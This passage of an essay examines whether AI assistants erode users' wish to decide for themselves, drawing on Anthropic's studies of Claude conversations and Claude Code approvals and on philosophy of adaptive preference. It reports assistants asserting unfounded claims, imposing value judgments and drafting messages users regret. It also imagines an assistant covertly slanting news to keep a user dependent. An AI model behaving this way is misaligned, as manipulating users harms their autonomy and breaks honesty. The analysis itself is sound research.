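In the experiment, the researchers chose a newspaper, advertised it and paid students to look at it, and the students' demand for it rose. A company that wanted people to depend on its assistant could do much the same with a free trial and discounts. The demand that experience creates is therefore not necessarily more authentic than the earlier indifference. But if four months of use can change what people want, that indifference is poor evidence of a settled preference.

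The Beijing and German results also suggest that the kind of break from an assistant matters. East Germans lived under a new system for decades, and many kept part of their old preference. The students' demand rose within months when someone gave them a reason to use their new freedom. The comparison is loose, because one study concerns views about the welfare state and the other a product whose quality readers could check. Still, Nadia would probably regain less interest from a month in which she switches off her assistant and stays at home than from a month in which she plans a trip.

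### How far the comparison with an AI delegate goes

Each of these delegates made the same choices for many people. East Germany's leaders imposed one system on millions, shops stock what sells in their region, and the Great Firewall blocks the same sites for everyone. An AI assistant can start from one user's existing tastes, which leaves the user with less to adapt to. It can also lead the user away from those tastes in steps small enough for the user to accept each one, which no government could do for each of its citizens. Tailoring could therefore make an assistant's influence weaker or stronger than these cases suggest.

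Most East Germans also couldn't leave. After the Wall went up, only slightly more than 600,000 people moved west in 27 years. Someone who can't leave has a strong reason to make the best of what there is, and their neighbours live under the same system. Nadia can cancel her subscription, and some of her friends still plan their own holidays and talk about them. Both should make it easier for her to keep her old tastes. If nearly everyone she knew used an assistant, she would lose part of that protection even though she could still cancel.

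A government can influence preferences in ways that an assistant might not. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln list communist teaching in schools, control of the press, and habituation to an all-embracing state as possible causes of the German result, but their data don't separate them. Only habit has a close counterpart in an assistant that books holidays without comment, so if teaching and press control were the main causes, the result is weaker evidence about Nadia. An assistant that also picked her news would be more like the East German state.

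The most important difference is that none of the three studies measured whether people wanted to decide for themselves. Nadia could keep buying her old coffee for twenty years and still resent anyone who chose it for her.

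## Usage records and surveys of people who use AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants have records of what millions of people ask the assistants to decide. Unlike the East Germans or the Beijing students, these people use the same kind of delegate as Nadia. The records show what users do when no experimenter is watching, but seldom what they wanted before they started using an assistant.

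### Conversations that could distort a user's judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of how often an AI assistant might undermine its users' judgment. It covers 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which a quarrel between Nadia and her sister over a holiday can illustrate:

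- **Beliefs:** Claude tells Nadia, without evidence, that her sister is jealous of her.
- **Value judgments:** Claude rules that her own needs should come before her family's, and she accepts this although she values her family more.
- **Actions:** Claude writes an angry message, and she sends it unchanged although she would rather make peace.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. A small version of Claude first set aside those with little relevance, such as requests for help with code. A larger version then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. In its summary of the study, Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

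| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Potential distortion of actions was the most common kind at the two lower grades and the least common at the highest. A moderate grade meant that the user regularly handed over significant but isolated decisions, and a severe grade meant that the user handed over many decisions in several areas of life. Some people let Claude decide what to write to a former partner, but very few seem to hand over decisions across much of their lives. But the researchers judged each conversation separately, so they could miss someone who lets Claude decide what she eats in one conversation and what she does with her savings in the next.

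The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. An assistant like Nadia's, which deals mostly with personal matters, would probably have a higher rate than Claude as a whole.

These grades describe what a conversation could lead to. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a patient's dependence on a doctor, who could mislead the patient but may well act in their interest. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and soon regretted it, because the words didn't feel like their own. Both percentages are probably too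 low, since few people return to a chat to report a regret.

The grading was also imprecise. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a mild case graded as moderate counts as a success. Severe cases are so rare that if the model wrongly gave a severe grade for beliefs to one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases in the table. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture of behaviour and shouldn't be read as a precise measurement.

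The study could also miss both of the changes that would keep Nadia from taking decisions back. It defines disempowerment by comparing people's actions with their values, and a single transcript shows at most the values they hold now. If years of advice had changed what Nadia values, a message that expressed her new values would count as her own. If she no longer cared who decided, the study still wouldn't count her as disempowered, as long as her beliefs were accurate and the decisions suited her values.

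### What the ratings show

Users can rate a conversation with Claude thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues graded a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs, but it was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

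Low ratings were to be expected in the cases where users had acted against their values, because the researchers identified those cases partly by looking for expressions of regret. A user who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the reply would not have counted. The researchers also didn't follow the same people from the advice to its consequences, so the ratings are weak evidence that people enjoy handing over decisions until they have to live with the results. The result for false beliefs doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that users can be satisfied with a conversation that has misled them.

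Ratings matter because developers use human feedback to train assistants. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to get Claude to take over the user's judgment. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed how often Claude did this. On this evidence, training with these scores would neither strongly increase nor correct Claude's tendency to take over.

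The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase.

The rise might instead come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and another 480 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model avoids those errors and the complaints disappear, the same 20 conversations are now among 520, and the rate has risen from 2% to 3.8% although nobody is using Claude differently. Sharma and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that users may have become more comfortable discussing sensitive subjects, but they don't attribute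 the rise to any single cause.

Anthropic used its own models to study its own product, and outsiders can't check the results against the conversations, which are private. The findings don't flatter the company, which is some reassurance. Anthropic acknowledges that analyses by AI companies often address the company's questions rather than those of independent researchers. In spring 2026, it ran a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data.

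### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to recording whether people take decisions back. It examines Claude Code, the coding agent used in the trial with analysts. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. About 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval among people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had reached about 750.

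Interruptions also rose with experience. New users stopped Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic explains that people who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, while people who let Claude run must step in when something goes wrong. It interprets the combination of letting Claude run and interrupting more often as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder, however, reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

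Whether experienced users intervene more overall than new users depends on how often Claude asks for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users refuse 3% of permission requests. If this rate applies to new and experienced users alike, and Claude makes two requests per turn, a new user would refuse or interrupt about 10 times in 100 turns and an experienced user about 13 times. With ten requests per turn, the new user would refuse or interrupt 29 times and the experienced user 27 times. The published percentages therefore don't show whether intervention rises or falls with experience.

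Most interruptions also have little to do with wanting to decide. In a sample of 500,000, Claude classified 32% as users supplying missing technical information or corrections, and 17% as users responding to Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. In 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Only these last two groups resemble taking a decision back. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they take back the work in about 1.3% of turns.

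People may keep control of the decisions they care about and give up the rest. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A programmer who has stopped reading requests to open files may still have firm views about how to build the program. Similarly, Nadia might let her assistant book any train but insist on choosing the destination.

Users may not be deciding much when they click "approve." Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it published to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, but one would expect such a decline when people see the same prompt repeatedly.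 A user who turns on automatic approval after many such requests may be giving up very little control.

The delegate may also have improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A rise in *g* could explain the drop in interventions without any change in *v*.

Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that the most experienced were heavy users. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. These people may have been keener on automation from the start, while people who disliked it may have left before they gained much experience. Comparing each user's first sessions with their later ones would reduce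 this problem.

Later records will be harder to interpret because the default has changed. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans began in automatic mode, in which a classifier checks Claude's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Manual approval had been the default, but users who had not already fixed their own setting now have to switch back to it. A rise in automatic approval after that date could therefore come entirely from people who left the new default in place.

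### Switches for personalised feeds

Some laws require companies to let users turn a delegate off. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which is the analysis of a user's personal data to predict what they like. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to offer either an option that isn't tailored to the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. There seem to be no reliable public figures on how many people use these options.

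The nearest figure to the share of people in Europe or China who turn off personalisation on a video app comes from the X experiment, where 24% of participants were already using the chronological feed. But it is a poor estimate of that share, because the participants were active American users of X who had agreed to take part in research.

If uptake proved low, one reason could be that the switch is hard to find. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a non-profit campaigning group in Brussels, has complained about this to regulators. It alleged that Meta broke Article 38 on Instagram and Facebook (EDRi, 2025) and that YouTube's option is counter-intuitive and difficult to access (EDRi, 2026). Sitra's *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*, a Finnish guide, shows that the difficulty varies. LinkedIn lets users change the order of posts from the feed itself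 and gets five out of five for usability, while TikTok's switch is in a settings menu.

Suppose 3% of users turn off personalisation when the switch is in a menu, and 12% do so when it is at the top of the feed. In this invented example, a fall in *c* alone could quadruple uptake, and the additional 9% would have wanted the other feed all along.

People may also find the switch and dislike what it does. Turning off personalisation replaces TikTok's main feed with videos that are popular locally and worldwide, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* (2024) expresses doubt that an entirely non-personalised feed is much use. Someone who tries it and switches back may simply have found the personalised videos better, which is a case of high *g*.

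When a user turns off personalisation, TikTok still selects the videos, using popularity instead of a profile. Someone who strongly wants to choose what she watches would have little reason to prefer either method, and might search for videos herself. Someone who turns off personalisation may do so for privacy and be happy for TikTok to choose. Uptake of these switches could therefore be a poor measure of *v* even if they were easy to find.

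### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, the model used in several of the experiments on emotional support. Many users protested. Some said they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and others described losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying users.

The protest shows that some people had come to want one particular system and weren't satisfied with a newer model from the same company. Sharma and colleagues found similar attachment among users of Claude, with severe cases in roughly one conversation in 1,200. These users often treated Claude as a romantic partner or a substitute therapist. Some kept files about the relationship so they could restore the same "partner" in a new conversation. In most cases, the attachment was to the AI system itself rather than to a character the user had invented.

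The GPT-4o protest has serious limits as evidence about delegation. The people who complained chose to speak up, so their numbers don't show how common the attachment was. Nobody had measured what they wanted before they used GPT-4o. Some may have missed a writing style or a way of working that suited them, which is an ordinary judgment about quality. The sudden removal may also have made them want the model more, as reactance theory predicts.

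The protesters also wanted to decide for themselves which model they used, and they objected when OpenAI decided for them. A person can be strongly attached to a delegate and leave many decisions to it, but still have a high *v* for the choice of delegate. If Nadia's travel company replaced her assistant overnight, she might fight to get it back and still not want to plan her holidays herself.

### What people say they want

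Researchers can survey people directly about control, but the answers depend heavily on the question. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values each came up in fewer than a quarter.

People wrote only a few sentences, so these percentages reflect what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention manipulation might still have objected to it if asked. The researchers also put bias and attempts to influence users in one category, although objections to bias are mostly about accuracy and objections to influence may be about who shapes the user's views. Two people who categorized the same answers reached only moderate agreement.

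Many respondents distinguished between what an AI system should do by default and what it should do on request. Nadia, for example, might welcome an assistant pushing her to try new kinds of holiday if she had asked it to, but object if she had not. A survey that asked only whether AI should influence people would not distinguish these two cases.

People express more caution when a question describes an agent that acts, as the Australian survey did. This could be because they have a high *v* or because they doubt the agent.

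Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, shows how the two can diverge. Twelve people in the UK helped to design AI agents that would represent their preferences about household energy. At first, all of them favoured an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence once it had earned their trust, and one participant, who found energy tariffs baffling, was happy to let AI find the best one. A requirement for permission that people would drop once they trusted the agent belongs mostly to *g*, because someone with a high *v* would want to keep making the decision even if she trusted the agent completely.

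Most participants came to feel that their agents represented them well, and some felt the agents expressed their preferences better than they could. When Fell asked people and agents the same questions separately, their answers partly matched, but the agents' answers were more decisive and more alike. Few people have settled views about energy, so it is hard to tell whether an agent is reporting a preference or helping to form one. Twelve participants are too few to show how common this is. But the study gives a reason to doubt that people who report less concern after using an agent for a while do so because the agent has earned their trust.

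People who express strong concern in surveys may still rarely use an off switch. Suppose Nadia's *v* is 5, her assistant's advantage is 4, and the burden of resuming is 2. She truthfully answers in a survey that she cares about deciding for herself, but she leaves the decision with the assistant because 5 is less than 4 + 2. Her neighbour has a *v* of 1 but distrusts AI companies. He also expresses concern, and he turns his assistant off because he thinks it works against him, which makes *g* negative. A researcher who used either their answers or their behaviour to measure *v* would be wrong about at least one of them.

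Existing records could provide a better measure. Of the times Claude Code stops on its own, 35% are to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user can pick one or tell Claude to choose, and either reply takes a few seconds, so *c* is close to zero. Anthropic could count how often the same users tell Claude to choose in their first month and in their twelfth. To allow for growing trust in Claude's judgment, it could look only at choices between options that users had rated as equally good, where they have little to gain from letting Claude choose. If users still handed over more of these choices over time, that would be fairly direct evidence that *v* was falling. A comparison group that rarely delegated would help to show whether delegation had caused the fall.

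## Philosophical accounts of adaptive preference

Even if researchers ran the missing experiments and found that years with an assistant had weakened Nadia's wish to decide for herself, they would still need a reason to call this bad for her. She is content, and she could plan her next holiday herself if she wanted to. Philosophers have debated adaptive preferences since the early 1980s, though mostly with much poorer and less free people in mind.

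### The fox and the grapes

The usual starting point is *Sour Grapes* (1983) by Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist. In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we measure welfare by how well people's wants are satisfied, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't make him worse off. But he stopped wanting them because he thought he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him. Elster calls such a preference adaptive and means it as a criticism, whereas von Weizsäcker's formal definition describes a pattern that may be harmless.

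Elster objects to how the fox's preference changes. A causal process the fox isn't aware of spares him the frustration of wanting grapes he can't reach, though he hasn't learned anything about them or decided to want less. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people recognise the limits on what they can have and deliberately try to want something within them. A violinist who injures her hand, for example, might set out to love teaching. Like the fox's, her wants change because of what she can't do, but she directs the change.

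Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. His essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), discusses a farm labourer who doesn't want to move to the city but would come to prefer it after moving. The labourer may have discovered what city life is like, or may have got used to it. Elster suggests sending him back to the countryside. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something, but if he soon prefers the countryside again, his preference follows his situation.

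Nadia could try the same check by planning her own trips for six months and then returning to her assistant. If she still wanted to plan, she would have learned something about planning during those months. If the wish faded again, her preference would depend on her current arrangement, and we would learn little by asking her which she preferred. The check isn't conclusive because, as Elster points out, addiction can also be hard to reverse. He also sees a drawback in too much experimenting, because people who had to spend every second year in the countryside would be better informed but have less character.

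Elster treats deliberate manipulation as a separate matter. The political theorist Steven Lukes had suggested that the supreme form of power is to make people want what you want them to want. Elster doubted that rulers can do this on purpose. He argued that contented subjects are useful to their rulers, but that they become content because discontent would be unbearable.

A recommender system fits neither explanation well. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, nobody planned the shift in users' tastes, and the users were not consoling themselves for anything. The shift happened because it raised engagement, so in a real system the company's benefit could help explain why people's wants had changed.

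### Satisfaction as a measure of welfare

The economist Amartya Sen used the same idea to criticize measuring welfare by satisfaction. He argued that very deprived people often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. One of his examples is a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but they hardly ever described their health as poor or indifferent. Widowers often did, so an official who relied on the survey would have sent doctors to the men instead.

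In their introduction, Sen and Williams extend the point to freedom, arguing that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it. Under a severely oppressive regime, a person may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may never have had the experience that would make it seem worth wanting.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly observed that some women in India had come to regard low pay or a husband's violence as part of life. She and Sen both concluded that governments should consider people's satisfaction and also their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

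These arguments justify distrust of contentment as evidence of well-being, but they don't show that every contented person is badly off. Sen could tell that the widows were badly off because he had other information about their lives. The other information about Nadia is mostly good. She has pleasant holidays, money and friends, and no one is threatening her. Philosophers who want to find fault with her contentment therefore need a more specific test.

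### How the preference arose

Suppose Nadia used to love planning holidays, but her assistant has booked all of them for five years. A button in the app lets her take over at any time. She knows where it is but has no wish to press it.

In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) keeps Elster's focus on how a preference arose but finds it unclear what Elster thinks is wrong with adaptive preferences. An unconscious process can't be enough to make a preference suspect, because most preferences arise unconsciously, including the wish to eat or go to bed. Adapting to circumstances can't be enough either, since the character planner does that too.

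Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. He argues that people fail to decide for themselves when their preferences result from covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from that person.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience leaves wanting ice cream. Each of them thinks ice cream is simply nice. If the cinema told them what it had done, the flashes could no longer fully explain their desire. They would either find another reason to want ice cream or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them.

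Nadia's contentment is not enough to judge her case. Suppose she got out of the habit of planning and lost her enthusiasm for it as a result. She can say, "I stopped caring because I stopped doing it, and I don't mind." An outsider would explain the change the same way, so Colburn would find no covert influence.

Now suppose that Nadia's assistant had spent five years putting stories about botched bookings at the top of her news feed, because people who read them cancel less often. She thinks that planning a holiday yourself is risky. If she learned why she had seen so many of these stories, she could no longer treat them as a fair sample or as a good reason for her belief. The influence was covert even if every story was true and she read every word.

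The choice-blindness experiments fit this test well. Participants who defended a face they had rejected could not have kept giving the same explanation once they knew about the swap. The stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues fits less well, because participants noticed the tailored arguments and were still swayed by them. An influence that persists after people know about it isn't covert, however strong it is. On Colburn's account, a preference shaped this way may still fail to be independent for other reasons, because he says freedom from covert influence is necessary for independence but doesn't say it is sufficient.

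### What the preference is for

Some philosophers judge a preference mainly by the life it leads to. Nussbaum lists central capabilities that she thinks everyone should have. One is practical reason, which includes being able to form an idea of a good life and to think critically about how to plan one's own life.

A capability is an opportunity that people may decline to use. A person who fasts eats as little as one who is starving, but could choose to eat. By this standard, Nadia has lost nothing important as long as she could still plan a holiday competently. If her skills, or her confidence in them, have decayed so far that pressing the button would not help her, she is closer to the starving person than she thinks. Even then, holidays are a small part of life, but an assistant that also chose her job, her friends and her medical treatment would leave her little practice in planning anything.

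Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum relies on adaptive preference without giving a clear account of it. The perfectionism of the title is the view that some ways of living are better than others, whatever the people living them think. This view is in tension with Nussbaum's wish to respect citizens who disagree about what a good life is.

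Serene Khader, who writes about development programmes for women, accepts a modest form of perfectionism. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it arose in conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person would probably give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. Khader keeps the idea of flourishing minimal so that people from very different cultures could accept it.

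Nadia's preference doesn't meet the first two conditions. People flourish without planning holidays, and she lost interest in planning while living comfortably. Her preference might meet the third if six months of planning her own holidays revived her interest, but meeting that condition alone would show only that her tastes can change.

### Whether the person endorses it

Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, whether people formed them or changed them in response to the options they have. Someone who can't afford to travel abroad might come to prefer holidays near home, and would then have good reason to take them. Preferences in general are sensitive to people's past choices, and Bruckner thinks they still normally give people a reason to pursue what they want, though other reasons can outweigh it.

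Bruckner therefore starts with a presumption in favour of adapted preferences and leaves each person to appraise their own. A preference is worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection, and suspect if they would reject it. He admits that the idea of reflection needs more work. Someone might reflect carelessly and endorse contradictory preferences, but if we required full information about every alternative, nobody could meet the standard.

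One objection is that people with very low aspirations could waste their lives and still endorse them. Bruckner resists it because he doesn't think a person's talents determine which desires are worth having. On his view, if Nadia could have been an outstanding travel writer but is happy never to look at a map again, that is up to her.

She passes easily if reflection means asking herself whether she likes not having to plan, but it is less clear that she passes if she must also consider why she likes it. In the version with the slanted news feed, she might withdraw her endorsement once she knew the cause. A test that includes reflection on causes gives many of the same verdicts as Colburn's, but it leaves the decision to her. If she learned about the slanted feed and was still glad not to plan, Bruckner would not object to the preference, and Colburn could accept that she now holds it for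 her own reasons.

### The charge of disrespect

Telling people that their preferences are adaptive can be insulting. Many disabled people report that their lives go well. Someone who attributes these reports to adaptation may end up treating contentment, like complaints, as evidence of a bad life, on the grounds that the person has stopped noticing how bad it is. Similarly, if Nadia's friends treat "I'm happy with it" as a symptom of adaptation, nothing she says can persuade them otherwise.

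Khader replies that people who seem to have adapted are often making the best of poor options. A woman who lets her husband and sons eat first may know that she is hungry. She may be accepting hunger in exchange for security that she can't get any other way, and would happily eat more if she could do so without losing anything. Treating her as someone whose judgment has failed would be mistaken and disrespectful. Khader thinks that aid workers should suspect a problem, then ask the people concerned what they value and what they are giving up, and plan any change with them.

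In a later reply, Terlazzo applies the test to a person's options rather than to the person. Someone may lack autonomy because she has too few decent alternatives, whatever she chooses. Critics can therefore object to her circumstances without claiming that nobody could autonomously want her life. A woman might freely choose a life of obedience in a convent if she could also have had an education and a career. If she had no such alternatives, the problem is the limited options she was given.

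*Adaptive preferences in medicine* takes a related approach to patients. It proposes that clinicians stop judging a preference in isolation and try to understand how it came to make sense to the patient, given how the patient and their surroundings had shaped each other long before the clinician met the patient.

These replies suit Nadia's case quite well. Someone worried about her could ask whether planning her own trip is still a decent option, and what she thinks she would gain or lose by it. Neither question implies that she doesn't know her own mind. But if all her alternatives are good, Terlazzo's account gives no reason to worry about her preference, even in the version where the assistant has been slanting her news.

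### An option that stays open

Elster's examples all involve something a person can't have. The fox can't reach the grapes, and the political subjects can't depose their rulers. Nadia could still have what she no longer wants, so she has no frustration for the process Elster describes to relieve. By his definition, her preference isn't adaptive.

He might still have a point if taking the decision back had been difficult earlier. Suppose Nadia's wish to decide, *v*, is 5, her assistant's advantage, *g*, is 3, and the difficulty of resuming, *c*, is 4. She would like to plan, but 5 is less than 3 + 4, so she leaves the decision with her assistant and feels annoyed about it. Over the next year she consoles herself that planning was always a chore, and *v* falls to 2. The company then adds the button, which reduces *c* to 1. She would have pressed it if *v* were still 5, because 5 is more than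 3 + 1, but now she doesn't. She looks like someone who freely ignores an open option, although she adapted while that option was nearly closed.

If *c* had been low throughout, something else must have reduced *v*, such as habit, lack of practice or the assistant's influence.

People can also want an option less because it is available. Elster calls such preferences counteradaptive, as when someone in Paris would rather live in London but would prefer Paris after moving there. If a button always let such a person take over the planning from an AI delegate, she might find planning less attractive, and removing the button might revive her wish to plan. It would be odd to conclude that having the choice had harmed her.

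The tests give the most clearly different results for three possible histories of Nadia's contentment. In the first, she lost interest through lack of practice and knows it. In the second, her assistant slanted her news to discourage her from planning. In the third, she openly chose to hand over her holidays along with her career, friendships and medical care, and has since lost the ability to manage them. The table shows whether each philosopher would regard her present preference as suspect.

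| Test | Lack of practice | Slanted news | Handing over almost everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: did she adapt to something out of reach? | No | No, but he would call deliberate slanting manipulation | No |
| Colburn: did covert influence produce it? | No | Yes | No |
| Nussbaum: does she lack a central capability? | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Khader: is it bad for basic flourishing, and did bad conditions produce it? | No | No | Perhaps not, because she chose in good conditions |
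| Bruckner: would she reject it on reflection? | No | Only if she considers the cause and objects | No |
| Terlazzo: did she lack decent alternatives? | No | No | Not when she chose |

The first history, probably the most common of the three, passes every test. Philosophers who still think something is wrong with it would need to explain why losing interest in planning holidays is worse than losing interest in chess.

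In the other two columns, adaptation itself may not be the main concern. In one, the problem is that the assistant misled her, which would be just as bad if her preference had stayed the same. In the other, the problem is that she can no longer run her own life. Someone could lose that ability without any change in her wants, and she would need help just as much.

### Shaping what people endorse

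Bruckner's test has the advantage of relying on Nadia's own judgment. It works less well if her assistant has also influenced the standards she uses when she reflects.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of endorsement, which distinguishes first-order desires for things, such as a drug, from higher-order desires about which first-order desires should move us. One addict hates his craving and wishes he could resist it, while another is glad to have it. Both take the drug, but Frankfurt thinks only the reluctant addict acts against his own will. Gerald Dworkin used a similar hierarchy to describe autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and accept them or try to change them.

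Higher-order desires, or meta-preferences, also have causes. As Colburn recounts, Marilyn Friedman imagines a wife whose upbringing has taught her to be obedient. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and she wants just as strongly not to have such rebellious desires. On the hierarchical view, she would become more autonomous by suppressing her desire not to wash the dishes. Friedman finds this implausible, since the desire for obedience is the one we should distrust.

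Nadia may have a modern version of the same conflict. She sometimes feels like planning a trip, then reminds herself that she doesn't want to be the kind of person who fusses over hotels. If she formed that ideal in her twenties, after watching her father ruin family holidays with spreadsheets, it seems to be her own. If it came from five years of cheerful messages from the assistant about how much time she was saving, her endorsement repeats what the assistant told her. Adding a third level of desires to approve the second would raise the same question about the third.

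John Christman therefore looks at how a desire developed. On his account, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. Their lack of resistance must not result from something that prevents them from reflecting properly, such as hypnosis, and they must not be deceiving themselves. We could apply this to Nadia by showing her a record of what her assistant did over five years and asking whether she would have objected.

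Her answer may depend on whether she considers the record month by month or as a whole. If her wish to decide fell from 5 to 2 over 60 months, it fell by an average of 0.05 a month. She might not object to any single month's change, because it is too small to care about, but she could still object to losing three-fifths of her interest in running her own trips.

When we ask Nadia also matters. At 2, she may watch the whole record with mild amusement, though at 5 she might have been horrified. Christman's rule about proper reflection excludes answers from someone who can't think clearly, but Nadia can think clearly at both times and just cares about different things.

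Alfred Mele uses a thought experiment to argue that people's autonomy depends on how they acquired their values. Ann is a devoted philosopher who has worked hard for years because of values she developed herself. Beth is equally gifted but has other interests. Their dean wants more output, so he hires brainwashers, who give Beth the same values as Ann overnight without Beth's knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to work and, when she reflects, fully approves of her values. A test based only on their present values and attitudes must therefore treat the two women alike. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's own capacities for controlling her mental life.

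If Mele is right, no survey of Nadia's present attitudes could settle whether her contentment is her own. Researchers would need to know how it came about. But her case is much less clear than Beth's. Her values changed over five years, during which she could have noticed, objected or switched the assistant off. Some influences, such as good arguments, engaged her judgment, while others, such as repeated exposure to mountain scenery, may have bypassed it.

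Defenders of endorsement can reply that everyone's values were shaped partly by influences they couldn't assess at the time. Parents instil values in young children, and most people still regard those values as their own. A historical account must therefore separate education from brainwashing without just listing the influences we dislike. Dworkin acknowledged this difficulty, and Colburn tried to solve it. Until someone draws that line convincingly, the history of Nadia's contentment can give her reason to re-examine it, but won't always be enough to settle what she should conclude.

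AI delegates have a practical advantage over parents and neighbours because they can keep records. If the assistant logged what it showed Nadia, what it left out and why, she could review the causes of her preferences in more detail than most people can. Without the log, applying either Colburn's test or Christman's would be largely guesswork.

### Becoming free by wanting less

Whether Nadia's preference is really hers is a separate question from whether she is free, and her contentment may not matter at all to whether she is free.

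Isaiah Berlin distinguished two ideas of liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* explains that negative liberty is the absence of obstacles, or how many doors are open to a person, while positive liberty is control over one's own life. Berlin first described negative liberty as the absence of obstacles to what a person desires, but later saw that this was a mistake, because people could then become free by getting rid of their desires.

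Suppose a prisoner wants ten things and his prison allows four of them. If he trains himself to stop wanting the other six, he can do everything he wants, although the prison allows nothing new. Berlin thought it absurd to call him freer. Freedom must therefore depend on which options are open to a person, including options he doesn't want.

By this standard, Nadia is free to plan her holidays because the button works. Whether she is content makes no difference. The argument counts against a company that defends removing the button on the grounds that nobody uses it, because its users would have one fewer option even though they might feel no loss.

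Philip Pettit (2011) extended Berlin's argument. He began with Thomas Hobbes, who held that a locked tennis court is no obstacle to a man until he wants to play. Berlin replied that every door must be open, including those a person doesn't prefer. Pettit then considered doors controlled by a doorkeeper. A prisoner who can't free himself by adapting his wants might try flattering the guard into leaving the doors unlocked. Pettit argued that becoming free by ingratiation is as absurd as becoming free by adaptation, because the prisoner still depends on the guard's goodwill. To be free, he needs the doors open and nobody with the unchecked power to close them.

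Pettit calls this freedom as non-domination. Nadia could lack it even though her button works. If the company can remove the button whenever it likes, she can plan her own holidays only with its permission. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o got the model back because the company chose to give in.

Critics may find this too demanding, since every shop can stop selling what its customers like. Pettit's answer is to check power rather than abolish it. If Nadia could easily move her records to a competitor, or if a law required the company to keep the button, her choice would no longer depend on the company's discretion. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act similarly protects the option to turn off personalised feeds, whether or not many people use it.

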